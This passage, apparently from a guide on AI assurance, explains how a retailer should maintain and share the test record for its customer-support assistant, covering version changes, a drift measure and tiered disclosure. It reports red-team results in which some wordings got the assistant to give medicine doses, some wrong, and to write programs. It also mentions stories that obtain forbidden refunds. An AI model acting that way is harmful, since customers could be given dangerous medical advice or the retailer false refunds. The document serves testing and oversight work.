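The entry on doses shows why a single average isn't enough. The assistant gave a dose in 8% of all tries, but in 60% of tries with the four wordings that worked. A parent who happened to use one of those wordings would be more likely than not to get a dose. The entries on programs matter most to a manager who wants to add a Python interpreter, because the live score of 3 in 26 would make adding one seem safer than it is.

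### When to reopen the record

A product can change while the model's name stays the same. In March 2026, users began complaining that the programming scaffold Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning setting from high to medium to reduce delays. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in conversations that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which lowered scores on one later test by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20.

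The service that lets other companies use the models directly was unaffected. A record that listed only "Claude Opus 4.6" would therefore have shown no change, although users had noticed one. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The changes weakened the product, so a buyer who tested it in March would have underestimated what it could do after Anthropic restored the higher setting.

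Models also change. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In their own small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but the same model can also give different answers by chance.

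Some changes should lead the retailer to reopen its record before the review date. A new model version, system prompt or reasoning setting can affect every result. A new tool mainly affects what the assistant can reach, so the tester can concentrate on the acts it makes possible. A larger token budget makes earlier failures weaker evidence that the model can't do something. So does a published elicitation result, such as a better scaffold for the same model or a prompt that a customer posts online. Someone should search for the product and model names once a month, since nobody will send the retailer such news.

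A recorded success stays valid longer than a recorded failure, because someone may publish a method that gets the assistant to do what it failed to do before. If the assistant repaired a program last month and has not changed since, it can still do so.

To find out how much a new version has changed, the tester can use a measure from *RADE* (2026). The tester sends the same saved requests to both versions and sorts each response by type, for example an answer, a refusal, a transfer to staff or a refund. The measure is

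D = share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

where g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the types of response from the old and new versions. If 14 of 200 responses change type, D is 7%, and the tester reads those 14. Some differences will be chance, so it helps to run the old version twice first. If it differs from itself on 9 of the 200, then 14 is not much of a change. The measure also misses changes within a type. A right dose and a wrong one both count as answers, so somebody still has to check the content.

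*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that changing the model and the prompt together carries the highest risk, and recommends testing each change separately. Anthropic introduced its instruction about short replies on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a customer comparing results before and after that day couldn't have told which one had caused any difference. The retailer can ask its integrator to leave a week between such changes.

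*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that an organisation should suspend an agent whenever its model version changes and restore it only after new tests. Suspending a support desk's assistant in the week before Christmas would probably do more harm than it prevented. The retailer could instead let the assistant keep answering questions but send every refund to staff until the assistant passes the refund tests.

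### Who should see it?

Customers have the most direct interest in the record. A parent usually can't judge whether a dose is right, but might ignore the assistant's answer if they knew that 5 of the 24 doses in the retailer's test were wrong. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to understand how it works or to pursue remedies.

Auditors and regulators need the methods as well as the conclusions, because they can't check a conclusion without knowing how it was reached. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. An insurer could use the record to price cover for false refunds or bad advice, instead of assuming the worst.

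Other buyers would also benefit from seeing the record. An integrator may sell nearly the same assistant to hundreds of shops, and if each shop spends $5,000 of staff time on tests, they pay many times over for similar information.

McCaslin and colleagues add that companies have hidden unwelcome results before. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured evidence about the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. A shop's chatbot is less dangerous, but a manager who wants to launch it before Christmas has a similar reason to leave a bad result out of the record.

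The most obvious reason to limit who sees the full record is that it could help people misuse the assistant. It would include the four wordings that obtained a dose and any story the tester found that gets a forbidden refund. That is a good reason to withhold the wordings but a weak reason to withhold the findings, since anyone can learn that a support assistant writes Python by asking it, as people did with Chipotle's Pepper.

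The record may also contain trade secrets, such as the integrator's system prompt, or documents that the developer supplied in confidence. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect developers to reveal proprietary techniques. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's policy, which allows the company to redact or summarise published results to protect intellectual property or safety. Both reasons can be legitimate, but an outsider can't tell which one explains a gap, or whether the company withheld a result because it was embarrassing.

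Legal exposure is harder to deal with. If a wrong dose harms a child, an earlier record could show that the retailer knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise the retailer not to write the finding down, or not to run the test. Following that advice may not protect the retailer, since a court could ask why it never checked for such a foreseeable risk. The record also looks better if it shows that the retailer promptly decided to add a filter. But if the retailer finds a problem and does nothing, the record makes its position worse, so a company that doesn't intend to fix problems has a reason not to look for them.

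Length is another obstacle. Few customers will read two tables about a chat window before asking about a kettle delivery, and a warning about medicines would be easy to miss in those tables.

### Different versions for different readers

One compromise is to give each group of readers only the detail it needs.

| Readers | What they receive | What the retailer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A short notice in the chat window | Methods, scores and technical limits |
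| Auditors, insurers and regulators, in confidence | Both tables, with a harmless sample request for each ability | Wordings that worked, and suppliers' confidential documents, unless the law requires them |
| The record's owner, security staff and the integrator | The full record, with the requests and transcripts | Customers' personal data, and anything a supplier has forbidden the retailer to share |

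The customer notice could read:

> This assistant uses a general-purpose AI model. It is here to help with orders, deliveries and returns. It may answer other questions, but its answers can be wrong. Please ask a pharmacist about medicines.

Similar designs already exist. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes software that produces an internal and a public system card from the same data whenever developers build a new version. Reuel and colleagues' tool displays the same results differently for researchers and for people who work on policy. Producing the internal record and the public notice from the same data makes the notice less likely to describe an outdated version of the assistant.

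The main weakness is that the retailer chooses what to leave out, and readers of the shorter versions can't see what is missing. For dangerous details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the full information to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. An institute is unlikely to do this for a shop's support assistant. The retailer's auditor could confirm that the notice matches the full record, but customers would have less reason to trust that confirmation because the retailer pays the auditor.

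Separate versions also do little to reduce legal exposure, because a court may be able to order the retailer to produce the full record. Each confidential copy adds another chance of a leak, so the wordings that worked should appear only in the internal version.

Readers also need a way to object when their experience contradicts what they have read. Dhar and colleagues recommend naming the team that handles these reports and publishing deadlines for its replies. The retailer could add a contact address to the customer notice and promise an answer within ten working days. If a customer shows that the assistant still gives out doses despite the new filter, the owner should reopen the record and correct the notice.
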